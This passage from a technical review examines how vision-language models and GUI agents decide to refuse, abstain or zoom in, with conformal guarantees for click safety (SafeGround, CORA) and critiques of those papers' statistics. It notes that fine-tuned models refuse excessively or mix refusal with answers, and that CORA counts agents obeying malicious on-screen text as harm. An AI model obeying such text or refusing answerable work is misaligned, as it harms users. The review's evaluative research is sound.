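Results on other benchmarks suggest that the signal is narrow. When He and Chen applied the trained 3B model to TUBench and UNK-VQA without retraining, its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.57 and 0.58. Some drop is expected because these benchmarks include geometry, program code and edited photographs, but both scores are close to chance (0.5).

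He and Chen present the TUBench result more favourably, reporting an average F1 score of 53.3%, slightly above GPT-4o's 52.2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of refusals that were right and the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. About half of the questions in each part of TUBench are unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would average about 65%, higher than both scores.

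In another experiment bearing on whether the signal controls the refusal, He and Chen trained the model so that its answerability score for a plain question would match its score in judgement mode. This improved its decisions by less than one point. The scores already separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost equally well in both modes, so there was little left to gain. They also found that adding the judgement prompt shifts the hidden state substantially in directions unrelated to answerability. These results suggest that the model's information about whether a question has an answer is fairly separate from its disposition to answer or decline, and that the prompt acts mostly on the disposition.

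"The model knows but doesn't say" is a fair description of VAD-R if "knows" means only that a probe can extract the information. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) describes the same pattern on TRAPSBench, a benchmark of synthetic physics videos. That study's own design would give stronger evidence because it can detect replies based on wording alone. It uses videos that show the scene but not the answer, and changes either the question or the video while keeping the other fixed.

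### Pushing a model towards refusal

If refusing is partly a disposition, it should be possible to change it directly. Hasanov and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of many directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. They collected unanswerable questions that LLaVA had correctly marked "Unanswerable", and answerable ones it had got right. From the features that differed most, they chose three typical of refusing and three typical of answering. While the model reads a prompt, their program changes its hidden state $h$:

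$$\tilde h = h + g(x)\,\alpha\,(v_{\text{refuse}} - v_{\text{answer}})$$

The two vectors are sums of the chosen features, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The factor $g(x)$, between 0 and 1, reduces that strength when the refusal features have low activation, which is meant to keep the model from declining answerable questions.

On UNK-VQA, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 33% to 50%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. The tradeoff was much milder than with the cautious prompt, but the harmonic mean of the two rates rose only slightly, from 35.2 to 38.7, and a similar intervention without the autoencoder reached 38.2.

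On MM-UPD, each answerable question has an unanswerable partner, and a model scores only if it gets both right:

| Method | Correct option missing | Options don't fit the question | Question doesn't fit the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Cautious prompt | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Threshold on token probability | 41.3% | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Steering | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
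| Steering and cautious prompt | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% |

In Hasanov and colleagues' figures, steering alone beats the cautious prompt only on questions that don't fit the image, although they write that it does so in all three parts. Combining steering with the prompt beats the prompt alone in all three. Steering does worst when the correct option is missing. In that case the question fits the image, and the model has to detect that none of the choices matches the image. They conclude that no single internal signal governs abstention, which agrees with the poor transfer of Rep2Act.

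Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, examined what makes three small open models refuse when the image and question stay the same. They used 900 unanswerable questions about 176 images. Without instructions, the models refused 14% to 35% of the questions. An instruction to refuse if the image lacked evidence raised the refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points. An instruction to refuse requests that "should not be answered" raised it by 18 to 41 points, and worked better than the evidence instruction for the smallest model. The questions were harmless, and an instruction about harmful requests had little effect on two of the models, but it raised the smallest model's refusal rate by 10 to 13 points.

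Refusals also depended on where the instruction was placed. Putting the instruction about evidence after the question instead of before it lowered refusals by about 8 points in the two InternVL3 models and raised them by 15 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Across all the instructions, the change in position altered whether the model answered or refused for 14% to 24% of the questions. The evidence in the image stayed the same, so these refusals are an unreliable guide to what the model had detected.

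Further training had the strongest effect. After supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example replies, the three models refused 88% to 95% of the questions without any instruction. But in up to 31% of the replies, the model both refused and tried to answer. ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, had similar results, with up to 33% mixed replies. An agent program that receives a mixed reply has to treat it as either a refusal or an answer.

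The trained models did not learn to refuse everything. None refused to describe any of the 176 images, and accuracy on MMMU hardly changed. Both checks are lenient, though. Describing a picture is one of the easiest requests, and a harder test would ask answerable questions about small or half-hidden details in the same images.

Suresh and colleagues also steered the models with the average difference between the hidden states of refused and answered questions. This raised refusals by 1 to 15 points in every combination of model and instruction. A random direction of the same size had no such effect in the two conditions where they tried it. This shows that the steering direction can cause refusals. But all the questions used to compute it were unanswerable, so it may represent readiness to refuse rather than recognition of missing evidence. About a third of the questions were subjective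 or philosophical ones that no photograph could settle.

### Robots and screens

Wu and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos of homes and write questions for a household robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% were ambiguous or lacked information the robot would need. The team then built AbstainEQA, with 1,636 questions a robot should decline and as many it can answer. The table shows how often three models and people declined the first kind:

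| Reason to decline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit the description | 0.0% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| The information isn't in the video | 2.6% | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| The robot would have to touch something | 1.2% | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The question assumes something false | 0.9% | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | 0.3% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
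| Overall | 1.0% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 91.2% |

Gemini had the best overall figure of any model tested, but it did better than that figure on questions about missing information and worse on questions that required checking the scene. The wording of "Who put the vase on the table?" strongly hints that the question is unanswerable, as it would be for almost any video of an empty room. "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?" sounds normal, and a model has to look at the bed to find that there is no bear. Gemini declined fewer than half of the questions with a false assumption like this, and the other two models declined far fewer.

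Fine-tuning raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined from 27% to 83%, and 87% of its decisions were right. But the model had mostly learned to recognize unanswerable questions by their wording. Its accuracy was about the same when it was trained with random images (86%) or no images (87%), and a simple classifier based on word frequencies also reached 86%. Wording is not enough in a real home, where the same question can be answerable in one room but not in another.

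Ambiguous questions also make robots less efficient. In a simulated home, a navigation system reached the right place for 77% of clear questions and 61% of ambiguous ones, and the number of camera frames it processed rose from 36 to 51. It sometimes wandered or stopped too soon.

On screens, the nearest equivalent to a false assumption is an instruction to click something that isn't there. OSWorld-G has only 54 such instructions, too few for fine comparisons. If a model refuses half of them, the 95% interval for its true refusal rate runs from about 37% to 63%. A grounding model that can output only coordinates will fail all 54 regardless of its perception, because it has no way to refuse. These cases also differ from the two baskets, where the target is on the screen and only the arrow is missing from the model's copy. The small-detail questions in VAD-R are closer to that problem, but they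 don't involve clicking, so a wrong answer can't cause an unwanted action such as emptying a basket.

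## How does a confidence score become a rule for acting or holding back?

A developer can calculate the confidence threshold for clicking from how much harm a wrong click would do, or use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a limit. The second method can come with a statistical guarantee. But for clicks in professional programs, the strictest limit *SafeGround* reports would still allow 34% of accepted clicks to be wrong.

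### The price of a wrong click

As in the Effective Reliability measure, suppose a right click gains 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ and holding back gains nothing. If a click has probability $p$ of being right, making it gains $p - c(1-p)$ points on average. This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a right click gains 1 point and a wrong click loses 9, the agent should click only when its confidence is above 90%. At exactly 90%, it would make nine right clicks for every wrong one, and the gains and losses would cancel out. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, trace this line of work to C. K. Chow, who applied such a rule to character recognition in 1957. If holding back also loses points, for example because it takes up the user's time, the threshold falls. A loss of 1 point would lower it from 90% to 80%.

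The loss depends on where a wrong click would land. In the two-baskets example, the agent gave its choice of icon a probability of 0.55, so clicking is worthwhile only if the harm of emptying the basket is less than about 1.2 times the benefit of saving it, and the harm is almost certainly greater than that. If the wrong click could hit "Pay now" at a loss of 99 points, the threshold for clicking would be 99%. An agent that has misread the screen may also misjudge what a wrong click would do, so a cautious developer could base the loss on the most harmful control near the click, regardless of which control the agent thinks it is clicking.

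The rule can also go into the prompt, which leaves the model to apply the threshold itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for errors, which is 9 when $t$ is 0.9. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt to train models to do this did not make them behave differently at different thresholds. A threshold applied outside the model is easier to control, since the developer can adjust it by changing a number.

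### What a strict limit costs

The formula works only if the confidence is a real probability. With a score that merely ranks well, a developer can try thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one that earns the most points. Whitehead and colleagues did this in 2022 for questions about photographs. The table shows their most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, which was right about 70% of the time:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | Points per question, always answering | Points, raw probabilities | Points, trained selector | Coverage, selector | Risk, selector |
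|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 79% | 18% |
| 10 | 91% | −1.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 99% | −21.6 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 11% | 0.6% |

The risk in the last column is well below the break-even chance of error. With a penalty of 10, an answer is worth giving if it has up to a 9% chance of being wrong, but only about 5% of the accepted answers were wrong, because most of them were safer than the borderline cases. For the same reason, an agent with an average risk of 5% may accept some clicks that are far more than 5% likely to be wrong.

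A developer who can't assign a penalty to errors can limit their frequency instead. When risk, the error rate among answered questions, was limited to 1%, CLIP-ViL could answer 6.8% of the questions using its own probabilities as the confidence score, 12.4% using rescaled probabilities and 15.7% using a trained selector. A perfect confidence score would have allowed 66%. The selector was a small neural network that received the model's internal representations of the image, the question and the answer. It learned from 86,000 held-out questions to predict how accurate each answer would be. When the selector received only the image or only the question, CLIP-ViL could answer almost nothing at 1% risk.

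Those 86,000 questions were more useful for training the selector than for training the model. In a separate comparison, adding them to the model's training data raised coverage at 1% risk from 3.3% to 6.6%, while using them to train a selector raised it to 12.9%.

Newer models have the same problem on harder images. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) had models crop the part of an image that supported their answer, then trained a small selector to judge the answer, the choice of crop and whether the two fit together. On HR-Bench-8k, a set of questions about very large images, Gemini 3 Pro was right 90% of the time but could answer only 14% of the questions at 1% risk, up from 4.5% with a selector trained only to predict whether answers were right. OpenAI's o3 could answer 8%.

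A model may have to withhold most of its claims to keep errors low, even when its confidence score has a fairly good AUROC. In *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), with false claims limited to 5% of those made, a score with an AUROC of 0.84 let a model make only 18% of its claims about which objects were in an image.

### Ten clicks and three scores

*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, February 2026) applies selective prediction to clicks without needing access to the model's internals. It randomly samples ten clicks from the model, divides the screenshot into squares 14 pixels wide and counts the clicks in each. It ignores squares with at most 30% as many clicks as the fullest square, then joins adjacent remaining squares into regions.

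Each region gets a score $S$, the average share of the clicks per square. Dividing by the total turns these scores into shares $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_M$ for the $M$ regions. Three measures then describe how scattered the clicks are:

$$U_{TA} = \frac{S_2}{S_1}, \qquad U_{IE} = -\frac{1}{\ln M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat p_i \ln \hat p_i, \qquad U_{CD} = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat p_i^2$$

The final score combines three measures of doubt. The first compares the runner-up region with the leading one, the second is an entropy rescaled to a maximum of 1, and the third is the chance that two random draws from the shares fall in different regions. The third has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. A higher score means more doubt.

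Suppose six clicks land in one square on the left basket and four in one square on the right. The three measures are 0.67, 0.97 and 0.48, and the final score is 0.62. If all ten clicks land in one square, a special case of the formula gives 0.02. The squares are usually small enough to separate the two baskets, unlike the 50-pixel grouping in the tests by Kumar and colleagues.

The 30% rule causes an odd jump in the score between these two cases. A seven-to-three split scores 0.51, but an eight-to-two split scores only 0.04 because the program ignores the square with two clicks. *SafeGround* carries out one of the ten clicks at random, so in the eight-to-two case the agent has a one-in-five chance of clicking the less popular basket even though the score indicates near-certainty. Taking a click from the leading region would avoid this without extra computation.

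On ScreenSpot-Pro, the final score's AUROC ranged from 0.63 for GTA1-7B to 0.82 for GUI-Actor-2VL-7B. *SafeGround* could compute the average token probability for four of the six models, and its AUROC was 0.02 to 0.05 lower for each of them. That is a modest improvement for ten extra samples per click, although sampling makes the method usable with API-only models.

### From calibration clicks to a guarantee

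The threshold comes from a calibration set. Suppose a candidate threshold accepts $n$ of the labelled clicks, and $X$ of these are wrong. The observed error rate $X/n$ could be low by luck, so *SafeGround* computes an upper confidence bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least $\delta$, here 5%:

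$$\hat R = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le X) \ge \delta\}$$

The threshold passes if this bound is no higher than the limit $\alpha$ that the developer has set.

The calculation is easy when none of the accepted clicks is wrong. If the true error rate is $\alpha$, the chance of $n$ right clicks in a row is $(1-\alpha)^n$. For this to be 5% or less, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-\alpha)}.$$

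This gives 59 clicks for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. A single error raises these numbers to 93 and 473.

The 95% confidence applies to the random sampling of the calibration set, not to any single click. If a threshold's true error rate is above the limit, it will pass on at most one in twenty calibration sets.

*SafeGround* calibrates on a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro, or about 316 clicks. Holo1.5-7B, the most accurate open model it tests, gets about 166 of those right. With so few correct clicks, even a perfect confidence score could not certify an error rate below 1.8%. For very strict limits, the size of the calibration set can matter as much as the quality of the score.

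### Trying many thresholds

The bound is valid for one threshold fixed in advance, and the proof in *SafeGround* assumes such a threshold. But the paper's code tries every uncertainty value in the calibration set and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if stricter ones have failed. The proof doesn't establish the guarantee for a threshold chosen this way.

Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass in $m$ independent tests at level $\delta$ as $1-(1-\delta)^m$, which is 64% for 20 tests at the 5% level. Neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same clicks, so their results are far from independent and the real chance is probably much lower, though it can still exceed 5%.

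*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to correct for testing several thresholds. The simpler is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% chance of a wrong certification among the thresholds. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% would then take 117 error-free clicks with 20 thresholds, instead of 59, and 171 with 316 thresholds.

The other way is to fix an order beforehand, usually from strict to loose, test each threshold at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. The procedure can accept a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds follow. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that this holds even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold loosens. The paper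 also notes that an earlier version of its own software made the mistake of searching all thresholds without this rule.

Starting with a very strict threshold would end the search at once, because such a threshold accepts too few clicks to pass the test. In an image-classification example, Angelopoulos and colleagues leave out thresholds that accept fewer than 25 cases. *I-CALM* (2026) starts the search at several points and corrects for the number of starts.

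*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) tested such precautions on text models that choose among options supplied by the user and return a probability for each. When thresholds were chosen by observed accuracy alone, the promised accuracy failed to hold in 147 of 190 evaluations. With *Learn then Test*, it held in all 190. A third rule, apparently close to the one in *SafeGround*, used a confidence bound without the stopping rule. It let through more decisions on average than *Learn then Test* in 128 evaluations and fewer in none, but it lacks that method's guarantee.

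A weaker guarantee is available for thresholds found by searching. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) considers the loosest threshold whose observed error rate meets the limit. Its average risk can exceed the limit only by an amount that depends on how far the threshold moves when one calibration example is removed. With 316 examples, a 5% limit and a movement of five places in the ranking, the excess is at most three percentage points. The movement should be small if the score ranks examples well.

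The problem in *SafeGround* may therefore be minor in practice, and a small change to the program, stopping at the first failure, would fix it. The published results aren't enough to tell how minor it is. The average error rate over 100 random splits was below the limit, but that could happen even if far more than five of the splits exceeded it. Counting those splits would test this directly.

### What the guarantee achieved

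*SafeGround* passes doubtful clicks to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, instead of holding back. The table shows the combined system's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro for three of the six models. Gemini alone scored 53.3%.

| Limit on errors among accepted clicks | Holo1.5-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GTA1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 58.7% | 53.7% | not attainable |
| 38% | 57.9% | 54.7% | not attainable |
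| 42% | 55.7% | 53.0% | not attainable |
| 46% | 53.2% | 50.4% | 53.1% |
| 50% | 52.4% | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| Model alone | 52.4% | 41.6% | 46.9% |

At its best, the combination of Holo and Gemini reached 58.66%, compared with 53.28% for Gemini alone, so the two models must have failed on partly different tasks. With an error limit of 50%, Holo kept all its clicks because its overall error rate was already below that.

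The comparison depends on a low score for Gemini. The prompt asked for positions in pixels, which may have caused format errors like those in other tests of Gemini models. The POINTS-GUI-G paper lists Gemini 3 Pro at 72.7%. If this higher score is closer to its real ability, sending it every click would beat all the combinations in the table.

The lowest limit, 34%, matters more for safety because it allows about a third of the accepted clicks to be wrong. That is better than Holo's overall error rate of 48%, but still too high for an agent clicking near "Pay now". *SafeGround* attributes the minimum to wrong clicks with low uncertainty, which a threshold can't separate from correct ones. Ties probably contribute, because all clicks whose ten samples fall in a single square get the same score of 0.02.

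A more accurate model would need to abstain less. GPT-6 Astra misses only about 7% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, so it could meet a 10% error limit with little or no abstention. Limits of 1% or less would still be difficult to meet.

### Limiting harm instead of errors

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets a different kind of limit for phone agents. A trained model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the agent carries out the action only if the score is below a threshold. The guarantee limits the expected share of all proposed steps that are both harmful and carried out. Raising the threshold can only add such steps, so the method, conformal risk control, needs no correction for trying many thresholds. With 1,075 calibration steps and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 52 harmful steps from the calibration set.

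This limit applies to harmful actions as a share of all the steps an agent proposes, including those it doesn't carry out. If an agent proposes 1,000 steps, carries out 100 and does harm with ten of those, it meets a limit of 1%, although 10% of its actions were harmful. Feng and colleagues write that a 1% setting keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous actions on average, but this doesn't follow from their definition.

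Where harmful steps are rare, the limit may not restrict the agent at all. On the risky tasks in the *CORA* benchmark, the agent model AutoGLM had a harm rate of 3.6% without any safeguard and 4.4% with *CORA*. *CORA* did much better at deciding when to intervene, with an F1 score of 85% against 40%. Its definition of harm also includes obeying malicious users or on-screen text, so the results cover much more than misreading.

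### When the screens change

All these guarantees assume that the clicks an agent makes in use resemble the calibration clicks. *SafeGround* split a single benchmark at random, so its calibration and test data came from the same professional programs. Its results are therefore weak evidence that the guarantees hold for a program missing from the calibration set. Kamath and colleagues found that, at the same confidence, a text model can be right much less often on unfamiliar input than on familiar input.

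Brom and Weigang show how badly a guarantee can fail under such conditions. They calibrated Jev, a commercial text model, on English requests to be right in 95% of the cases it accepted. It met this target in only 8 of 51 other language settings. Guarantees calibrated on clean text also failed when requests contained ordinary typing errors. On two new sets of about 3,000 requests each, the rules with a confidence bound, including *Learn then Test*, failed to meet the guarantee in two of six cases. For a computer-use agent, comparable changes would be a redesigned toolbar, a dark theme or a smaller screenshot.

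When the mix of apps changes but the apps themselves don't, the developer can reweight the calibration examples. Feng and colleagues weight each app by its share of actual use divided by its share of the calibration set, within fixed limits. If a banking app supplies 10% of the calibration examples but 30% of the steps in actual use, each of its examples counts three times. Reweighting can't help with an app that has no calibration examples, or with one that looks different after an update.

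The more general remedy is to choose the threshold again on recent data. In an exploratory comparison by Brom and Weigang, doing this in every time window was the method that most often kept the error rate within the promised limit when a model's accuracy was declining. It requires a steady supply of new labels, and a limit of 1% would need at least 299 accepted clicks each time.

Clicks from the same task often involve the same program and the same mistakes, so 59 correct clicks from six tasks are weaker evidence than one correct click from each of 59 tasks. *Adapt or Calibrate?* has a similar problem because five models answer each medical question, so it treats the question, rather than the answer, as the unit. A developer could likewise treat each task as the unit, but would then need many more tasks.

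### From one click to a whole task

A limit per click becomes much weaker over a task. If errors are independent and the agent can't recover from any of them, the chance of completing $k$ clicks without an error is $(1-r)^k$, where $r$ is the risk per click:

| Risk per click | 10 clicks | 20 clicks | 100 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 34% | 1.6% | 0.02% | almost 0 |

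For 90% of 20-click tasks to be free of errors, the risk of an error per click would have to be about 0.5%. Certifying that would take 569 accepted calibration clicks without an error.

Real errors probably cluster, since an agent that misreads an icon once may misread it each time it appears. At the same average risk, clustering leaves more tasks error-free. With a 1% risk of error per click, 20-click tasks contain 0.2 errors on average, so at least 80% of them are error-free however the errors are distributed. The share could reach 99% if the errors were concentrated in as few tasks as possible. Some tasks can also succeed despite a miss, because the miss is harmless or the agent recovers from it.

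Pauses also compound over a task. If each click independently has an 80% chance of being accepted, an agent will get through 20 clicks without pausing in only about 1% of tasks. A strict threshold can therefore make an agent safe but nearly useless, unless the agent can resolve most uncertain clicks without stopping the task.

A limit on the average error rate also allows the errors to fall where they do the most damage. Ten wrong clicks among 1,000 meet a 1% limit even if all ten are on "Pay now". A developer could set a stricter threshold for clicks that might spend money or delete files, as the cost rule suggests. But certifying even a 1% limit for those clicks alone would take 299 accepted calibration clicks of the same kind, all correct.

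## When does looking again help?

An agent that stops whenever it is unsure about a click will finish few tasks. It can often resolve the uncertainty by looking again, provided the second look gives the model information it lacked. That could be detail lost when software shrank the screenshot, a page that has since finished loading, or a view from another side of the room. Looking again helps little if the same model processes the same pixels with the same expectation.

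Results from Tang and colleagues show that a model can gain more from seeing part of a screenshot enlarged than from trying again with the same view. UI-Venus-7B hits 50.0% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro with one click. When it makes eight random attempts from the same screenshot, at least one hits the target in 58.2% of the tasks, which is the most that any method of choosing among those eight clicks could achieve. UI-Zoomer, which lets the same model see an enlarged part of the screenshot, reaches 61.8%.

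A second look can give the model new information without adding detail to the image. When Fu and colleagues enlarged the whole screenshot in the "Chip planner" case, they added no detail, but the icon covered more patches and so reached the language part of the model in more tokens. Sharpening software is riskier because it may add details that the original pixels don't support. If the arrow in a basket icon has shrunk to two grey pixels, for example, the software could turn them into a convincing cross. The zoom tool in *ZoomLynx* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) can return a sharpened copy along with a plain crop, but *ZoomLynx* doesn't allow a high-confidence answer to rest on the sharpened copy alone.

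### Zooming where the samples disagree

UI-Zoomer needs no training. The model predicts a box around the target eight times, with some randomness, and a program computes a score from the boxes:

$$S = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_i$$

The first part measures agreement. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The second part averages the token probabilities $c_i$ of the eight replies. If $S$ is above a threshold, the program clicks the centre of the box that agrees with the most others, and otherwise it zooms in.

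Suppose four of the eight boxes fall on the left basket icon, two on a "Save" link 300 pixels above it, and one each on two unrelated buttons near the top of the page. Seven of the 28 pairs of boxes coincide, so the agreement is 0.25. With an average token probability of 0.7, $S$ is 0.95. That is below 1.0, the threshold for UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, so the program zooms in.

The spread of the boxes determines the size of the crop. The program discards the quarter of the boxes furthest from the median position, which here are the two on unrelated buttons. For the remaining $K$ boxes, it adds the variance of their centres $z_i$ to a term for their size $s_i$:

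$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i (z_i - \mu)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \left(\frac{s_i}{4}\right)^2$$

It does this separately for width and height. The crop is a square whose side is five times the larger $\sigma$, or 512 pixels if that is more. In the example, the vertical $\sigma$ is about 141 pixels, so the crop is about 708 pixels wide and includes both baskets and the link. The model receives an enlarged version of this crop and predicts one more box, without randomness. The program then converts the box's position back to the full screen.

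| Model | Benchmark | One look | UI-Zoomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 27.6% | 41.0% |
| GUI-G²-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 48.7% | 61.4% |
| UI-Venus-7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 50.0% | 61.8% |
| UI-Venus-72B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 59.2% | 67.8% |
| UI-Venus-7B | UI-Vision | 24.4% | 33.7% |
| UI-Venus-7B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 94.0% | 94.9% |

The largest gain on ScreenSpot-Pro, 13.4 percentage points, raised Qwen's accuracy by almost half. The method helped least on ScreenSpot-v2, where the screenshots are smaller and the model already hit most targets.

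### Is it better to zoom every time?

On easy screens, zooming in every time lowers accuracy and takes longer. When Tang and colleagues sent nearly all the ScreenSpot-v2 clicks to the zoom stage, accuracy fell below that of a single look and the running time nearly doubled. Another method, DiMo-GUI, which crops repeatedly for every task, lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 from 81.8% to 77.2% and increased the running time from 36 minutes to almost seven hours. Tang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to cropping, which removed the surroundings the model was already using to find easy targets.

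On ScreenSpot-Pro, zooming every time seems to work almost as well as zooming only on uncertain clicks. Tang and colleagues tested each part of the score alone with the threshold of 1.0. Neither part can exceed 1, so if the program applied the threshold as described, both tests sent every click to the zoom stage. Accuracy was 60.8% and 61.1% in these tests, compared with 61.8% for the complete score. The smaller gap is 11 of 1,581 tasks.

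Adapting the size of the crop added even less. A fixed crop of 30% scored 61.35%, solving seven fewer tasks than UI-Zoomer, although larger fixed crops did worse (59.6% at half size and 55.2% at 80%). Tang and colleagues tuned the threshold and crop scale for each model and benchmark combination, which could explain differences this small. On hard screens, nearly all of the gain comes from enlarging the image. Measuring doubt is useful mainly because it lets the agent skip the second look on easy clicks, which probably make up most of its work.

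The score can also fail to trigger a zoom when the boxes are split between two similar elements. If five boxes fall on the left basket and three on the right, 13 of the 28 pairs coincide, so the agreement is 0.46. With an average token probability of 0.85, the score is 1.31, and the program clicks the left basket without zooming. Even with a four-to-four split, it would zoom only if the average token probability were 0.57 or lower. Such low values seem to be rare, because a gate that used token probability alone with a threshold of 0.6 scored 50.2%, almost the same as never zooming. A developer could fix this by making the program zoom whenever the boxes fall on more than one element, but it would then zoom more often.

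Zooming in doesn't always help. In the failures that Tang and colleagues show, the target is a tiny icon among several similar ones, and the model still chooses the wrong one in the enlarged crop. If all eight boxes are on the same wrong icon, the program doesn't zoom in.

### Waiting for a click to fail

An agent could also act first and look more closely only when something goes wrong. *Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) introduces RegionFocus, which takes a closer look on live web pages when the agent clicks an empty area or repeats an action without effect. Still screenshots can't react to a click, so the program marks the proposed click with a pink star and has the model judge whether the click is right.

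The model then picks a point to focus on, and the program crops regions around it, each typically half the screen's width and height. The model proposes an action for each crop. The program marks the proposed actions with stars on the full screenshot, and the model picks one. If the page is live, the browser can redraw the region at a larger size, which adds real detail, but with a still screenshot the program can only enlarge the existing pixels.

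This trigger takes little computation, but it mostly detects harmless mistakes. It detects a click on an empty part of the page because nothing changes. If the agent mistakenly clicks the icon that empties the basket, however, the browser carries out the action normally, so RegionFocus would start only if the model itself judged the click to be wrong.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, RegionFocus raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy from 47.8% to 61.6%. Luo and colleagues report this as a gain of over 28%, which is relative to the starting accuracy. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RegionFocus reached 33.5%, compared with 41.0% for UI-Zoomer. RegionFocus's larger crops may explain part of that gap, since half-size crops also did worse than smaller ones in tests by Tang and colleagues.

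Luo and colleagues also tested complete tasks on 15 real websites. With RegionFocus, UI-TARS-72B's success rate rose from 44.1% to 59.5%, while the agent took about 20% more steps and used RegionFocus 5.8 times per task on average. Success rates fell on some sites, with UI-TARS-72B dropping from 64.9% to 50.3% on arXiv and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 30.2% to 17.1% on Google Maps. Each site had only about 43 tasks, so some of these drops could be due to chance.

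When zooming in failed, the model often zoomed in again on a place it had already examined, even when the prompt listed the coordinates it had tried and told it to avoid them. Marking those places with stars on the screenshot worked better. A 7B model succeeded on 43.2% of a subset of the website tasks with the stars and 37.2% with written coordinates. Letting the model draw its own crop lowered success to 28.1%.

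### Training a model to choose its own crops

That last result dates from 2025 and concerns a model without training in cropping. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Eyes*, used reinforcement learning to teach the skill to Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 3,000 examples. The model first proposes a click and decides whether to crop, and if so where and how large. It then makes its final click from the crop. Apart from rewards for a correct click and a valid format, it earns a reward for the crop itself:

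$$R_{\text{tool}} = \lambda_1 \exp\left(-\alpha\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)^2\right) + \lambda_2\,\frac{\text{area of the target inside the crop}}{\text{area of the target}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the crop's centre to the target. A model that doesn't crop can still earn the first term by pointing close to the target, and Chen and colleagues expect this to prevent unnecessary crops. But a model that doesn't crop never earns the second term, so if a direct click and a click after cropping would both be right, the model earns more by cropping. The reward also has no penalty for a crop that is too large. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the trained model chose to crop.

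GUI-Eyes hit 44.8% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro. Chen and colleagues compare this with 40.2% for the best fixed crop and 30.2% for a single look, but both figures come from GUI-R1-3B, a different model of the same size. The gain seems to come entirely from text. GUI-Eyes hit 62.8% of the text targets but only 15.7% of the icons. The fixed crop hit 52.3% of the text targets and, judging by its overall and text figures, about 20% of the icons.

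ZoomLynx adds a third decision, when to stop. The model may zoom up to three times, and after any look it can answer or say that the image doesn't support an answer. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on more than 237,000 examples. Some start with a mistake the model actually made, such as a crop that missed the evidence, and continue with a larger model's correction. They then trained two further versions from this one, one on pairs of better and worse replies (DPO) and the other with a form of reinforcement learning (GSPO) whose reward penalized each zoom.

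Their test set, Aperture-580, consists of questions about images, not instructions for clicking, and separates questions that need a closer look from those that don't:

| Version | Zoomed when not needed | Zoomed when needed | First crop contained the evidence | Recovered from a bad first crop | Declined unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 83% | 47% | 41% | 70% |
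| Trained on examples | 28% | 87% | 71% | 56% | 80% |
| Plus DPO | 28% | 88% | 72% | 57% | 80% |
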